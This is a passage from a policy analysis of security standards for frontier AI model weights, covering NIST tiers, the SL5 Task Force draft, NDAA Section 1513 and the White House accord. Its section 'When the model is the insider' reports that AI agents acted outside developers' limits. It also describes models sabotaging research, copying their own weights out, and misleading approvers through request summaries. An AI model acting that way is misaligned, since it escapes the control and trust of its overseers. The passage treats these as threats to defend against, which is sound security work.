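- **Certification.** The company's own security chief approves its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance, and the same doubt applies to contractors' self-assessments under CMMC.

The largest limitation is that the protected network has no components the public can reach, so a developer that sells access to the same model needs another copy elsewhere. An attacker would go after that copy. The draft is therefore best suited to a model kept for internal use, at least until someone works out how to serve customers at a similar level of security.

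The draft also rests on expert judgment and reports no test of the complete design, a weakness it shares with NIST's standards. Its contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. Their involvement is a good reason to take the draft seriously, although according to the acknowledgments they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

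NIST is also developing a series of overlays, based on SP 800-53, for different uses and components of AI systems, including model weights. It recently renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems". In an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that the organization already has the moderate baseline in place, and invites suggestions for other starting points. The moderate baseline would suit a company that already meets ordinary federal requirements. A developer worried about OC5 attackers would need to start from a much higher baseline. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build their complete overlay on the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified information.

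### What developers aim to withstand

Leading developers publish policies that tie a model's security to how dangerous the model is. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared 12 such policies and treated weight security as one of their possible common elements. RAND noted in 2024 that companies often define their levels by which attackers a model should withstand, but had not yet set out concrete plans for the security measures.

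A target of this kind is useful because it lets outsiders ask whether a company's measures match the attacker it names. But it is a commitment about what the company will do once a model becomes dangerous enough, and doesn't show that its current systems would stop that attacker. To support a claim that they would, a developer would need to publish evidence such as the results of an attack by a skilled outside team. It would also need to publish the team's budget, time and access, because two developers could name the same attacker and test themselves very differently.

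The best available statement about the top level, SL5, is the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. According to the group, current best practice among frontier developers does not reach SL5, and developers probably won't reach it before AI systems can automate AI research unless they change course. The group exists to promote SL5, so it has some interest in stressing the shortfall, but it also works closely with the developers.

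Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. If both timelines hold, the model that most needs this protection could arrive before the buildings and chips are ready. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to speed up work on hardware, software, staff and facilities.

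### When the model is the insider

In 2026, AI developers' own agents acted outside the limits the developers had set. Neither NIST standard describes this threat. Both tiers restrict which programs may run and what each account may access, and those restrictions also apply to agents. But NIST's definition of an APT describes an adversary outside the organization, and its measures against insiders are written for human insiders.

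Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the network as a distinct kind of insider. They expect many of the defenses against state attackers to work against it too. A hardware limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or a model sends the file. But their draft has no measures specific to such models, and some existing measures may be weaker against them. Two-person approval adds little if an AI agent writes the request and both people rely on its summary of what the request will do.

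## Could these tiers become binding on AI developers?

The tiers could become binding on developers that sell AI to the Defense Department, because Congress has ordered the department to write security requirements for those developers. As of December 2026, the department doesn't appear to have published any. The requirements wouldn't apply to a developer that has no agreement with the department.

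The order is in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law enacted on 18 December 2025.

### What Section 1513 requires

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The definition of that AI explicitly includes model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop the system. The framework must cover theft, tampering and supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and training data that an attacker has altered to corrupt the model.

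The list of risks also includes insiders, but only those in the Defense Department's own workforce. The list isn't exhaustive, so the department can add the developer's employees.

The department must, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on existing documents, including NIST's SP 800 series, and build the framework as an extension of programs such as CMMC. Section 1513 doesn't name SP 800-171 or SP 800-172, but they are the obvious starting point because both belong to the series and CMMC Levels 2 and 3 already use them.

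The framework's strictest requirements are for the most capable AI systems, which Congress expects to interest attackers most. These requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are government systems that handle classified information, support intelligence work, are used to command forces or form part of a weapon. SP 800-172, the enhanced tier, protects unclassified information on contractors' networks, so the framework's top level should be stricter.

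It is uncertain how much stricter the requirements would be, because Congress didn't define "similar" and national security systems differ widely. Some hold top secret intelligence, while others are unclassified but essential to a military mission. The department could aim for the protection given to highly classified intelligence, as RAND does for SL5, or choose something much closer to what contractors already do.

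Congress also wants any additional top-level requirements to suit all of the department's software as far as feasible, although they may include parts designed for highly capable AI. Some of the most useful protections for weights, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, make little sense for ordinary software, so the department would have to use that exception to include them.

### Which companies it covers

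Section 1513 covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department under a contract or other agreement. The table applies that definition to some typical cases:

| Case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sells its model to the department | Yes | It develops AI that the department acquires |
| A cloud company hosts that model under its own defense contract | Yes | Hosting and storage count |
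| A developer's model reaches the department inside another company's product | Unclear | The developer may have no agreement with the department |
| A developer sells only to businesses and civilian agencies | No | The department hasn't acquired its AI |
| A defense contractor uses an AI tool in its own office | Generally no | The department hasn't acquired the tool |
| A developer is training a model it hasn't offered to anyone | Probably not | The department hasn't acquired the model |

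The omission of unreleased models is serious because models that developers keep for internal research, the main concern of the SL5 Task Force's draft, may be the most valuable to steal. A developer could protect last year's model to the department's standard and have no duty under Section 1513 to protect its unreleased successor.

It is also unclear which copies of a model the requirements would cover. A developer may serve the department from one site and commercial customers from ten others, all with identical weights. Protecting only the department's copy would not stop a thief from taking the same file from a commercial site, but if the requirements applied to every copy, the department would in effect regulate the developer's whole business. The definition covers the weights of an acquired system without mentioning location, which allows the broader reading. But Congress wants the requirements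 "narrowly tailored" to the technology and tasks involved, which favors the narrower one.

### Weighing security against speed

Before it imposes requirements, the department must weigh how much they would slow AI development and deployment against how much they would reduce security risks. Where feasible, it must also compare competing requirements openly, to get the most security for the least burden.

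Daily rebuilds of a training cluster, for instance, might take up three to four days of a 90-day run. The department would have to decide whether the extra protection justifies that delay. Congress set no rule for the comparison, and protection is hard to express in the same units as delay. Nobody can calculate the chance that a daily rebuild prevents a theft, even though a developer can calculate the days it loses.

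The department generally favors speed in AI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes its AI strategy as tolerant of risk and mentions a "Barrier Removal Board" that targets whatever slows AI down. He thinks this approach could weaken some of the law's more cautious provisions. But he thinks Congress and the department seem to agree on cybersecurity, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI.

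### Progress by December 2026

Congress set a deadline for an update on the framework's progress but not for the framework, as Crowell & Moring's client alert *CMMC for AI* (2026) points out. The update was due on 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* notes that the date has passed but doesn't report whether the department delivered the update. Neither the update nor the framework appears to be public. The department may have submitted the update privately, since it goes to congressional committees and Section 1513 doesn't require its publication.

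A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), covers the department's own use of AI and requires a department-wide security policy within the same 180 days. The policy must address several threats that SP 800-171 and SP 800-172 don't mention, including hostile prompts, malicious code hidden in saved model files, and "model extraction", which can include distillation. The department also had to report to the two Armed Services Committees on its AI security practices by 31 August 2026. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

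The suspension of CMMC's later phases, four weeks after the Section 1513 update was due, removed much of what the framework was supposed to extend. Level 3 was the natural base for the strictest requirements, but the department can't currently require it. The department can still write AI security requirements directly into its procurement rules, because Section 1513 calls for building on CMMC only where feasible. But it would then need another way to check that developers comply.

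Even without a suspension, the framework might take years to take effect. Crowell & Moring traces CMMC to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. The program began in November 2025, nearly six years later. At the same pace, AI developers would face their first requirements in late 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target date for SL5.

The next defense authorization bill may not speed this up. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft, has its own Sections 1512 and 1513, but they deal with rapid deployment of AI models and with autonomous weapons. The draft's summary lists no security tiers for model weights.

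### Four approaches from RAND

Procurement is only one way to make security requirements binding. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND studied how the US government and industry groups enforce security standards in other fields, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, payment cards and defense contracting. They count seven regimes, but their overview lists eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, relatively few of whom worked at AI developers at the time.

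They propose four approaches that they consider practicable. The ratings are theirs:

| Approach | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law covers all developers of high-risk models, with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers must meet standards to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
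| Industry certification | Developers agree on standards and can expel members that fall short | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures and receive intelligence and testing | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues suggest that government-led rules may be justified if policymakers believe AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements may be enough otherwise. Their ratings are informed judgments, because public data on security was too limited for them to conclude which existing regimes protect best.

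Section 1513 is closest to authorization for federal use, although it works through defense contracts, whereas Mitch and colleagues imagined an extension of FedRAMP. They warn that very strict requirements could deter developers from joining a voluntary program. That is a problem for Section 1513, because participation is voluntary and its top level is modeled on national security systems.

### The case for mandatory tiers

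Supporters of mandatory requirements argue that competition discourages developers from spending enough on security. A company that delays a model to build better defenses may lose customers to one that doesn't, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. A requirement that applies to all developers removes part of the competitive disadvantage. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, adds that procurement rules give companies a commercial reason to design security into their products.

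The record of defense contractors shows that a contract term achieves much less without compliance checks. Clause 7012 already required contractors to protect CUI when the Defense Department's Inspector General audited a sample of them in 2019. According to Mitch and colleagues, the audit found missing multifactor authentication, poor handling of known flaws and weak protection of CUI. Similarly, the government at first relied mainly on self-assessments in health care and found widespread noncompliance when it began auditing.

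Independent checks need staff and competent methods, too. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators enforcing the health privacy law fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, with only 60 at one point, while complaints rose. CMMC also had a shortage of assessors. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

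AI developers would be easier to cover than contractors because there are fewer of them. METR's comparison of security policies covered 12 companies, whereas SP 800-171 applies to tens of thousands of contractors. A government team could plausibly inspect a dozen companies in person every year. Finding inspectors who can judge a defense against a foreign intelligence service would be difficult, since few people can do this and the developers want to hire them too.

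The Defense Department has less leverage over frontier AI developers than over a machine shop that depends on defense work. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that in 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. A developer that would have to rebuild its data centers to meet the top level might reasonably give up a contract of that size.

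The department can also stop working with a developer. It left Anthropic out of agreements with eight companies in May 2026, during a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. In June, a presidential memorandum directed agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against administration policy, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). A developer that loses all its defense agreements is no longer subject to Section 1513, however dangerous its models are, whereas a law covering all high-risk developers would still apply to it.

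### Paperwork and small firms

Critics worry that companies will focus on passing the assessment and neglect security. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can become a "check-the-box" exercise. Toh (2025) raises the same concern about the law's sections on intelligence agencies in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, and says the result depends partly on whether officials turn vague criteria into concrete specifications. The phrase "similar to" a national security system is a vague criterion of this kind.

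Experience with contractors only partly supports this criticism. The 2019 audit found companies that hadn't taken required measures, such as multifactor authentication, that would have made them safer. This is evidence that the rules were poorly enforced rather than useless. The 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud supports the critics better, because the cloud held a federal authorization throughout. Rules therefore seem most useful for making careless companies adopt known measures. They are less reliable against a state, which can look for weaknesses in whatever the assessor didn't examine.

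The other common objection is that strict requirements favor large companies. Small defense contractors had good reason to complain about the cost of CMMC, but the $593,800 estimated for one certification would be under 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Protection against states would cost a frontier developer far more than that, but the developer would also have a much larger budget than a small contractor.

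The companies at risk of excessive requirements are smaller ones that adapt or host models for the department. A 30-person firm that customizes a freely available model counts as a covered entity. Its weights may need little protection from theft, since anyone can download the original model, but they would still need protection from tampering. Section 1513 requires security in proportion to the risk, so the department should be able to give such a firm light requirements. If it instead applies one level of security to every AI contract, it will repeat the problem that small manufacturers complained about.

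A voluntary program can put small companies at a disadvantage too. The White House hasn't published its framework for evaluating AI models before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that some companies working with open weights don't know whether they can submit their models, and that some fear customers will prefer rivals' "government-approved" products. Publishing the criteria would address part of this complaint at almost no cost.

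### The White House accord and other routes

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee.

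The accord's security provisions mainly address what models might do to others. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't hack systems in unintended ways. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't cover the theft of weights, so a company could follow them and still leave its weights poorly protected.

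The outside auditor will assess whether each company's controls work as intended. But the accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories plan to develop shared standards and accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Similarly, the electricity industry's voluntary reliability standards became mandatory under a 2005 law, after some companies failed to follow them and a major blackout struck in 2003.

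Two senators have proposed a narrower step. Their bill, S. 5601, would apply to companies with at least $100 million in defense AI contracts that have either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. According to The Vanguard USA, these contractors would have to report how they prevent weight theft, recertify that information at least every 90 days, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill would not require a specific level of protection, but the reports would let the department compare developers' defenses. Its thresholds would exempt most small firms. The bill was still a proposal in October.

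The government has already used a stronger tool, export controls, which can bind a developer that has no defense contract. In June 2026 it placed them on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took the models off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again, according to Forlini (2026) in *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. But if officials settle the security terms in private with one company at a time, other developers can't prepare for them, and outsiders can't tell whether the terms would stop criminals or state attackers.
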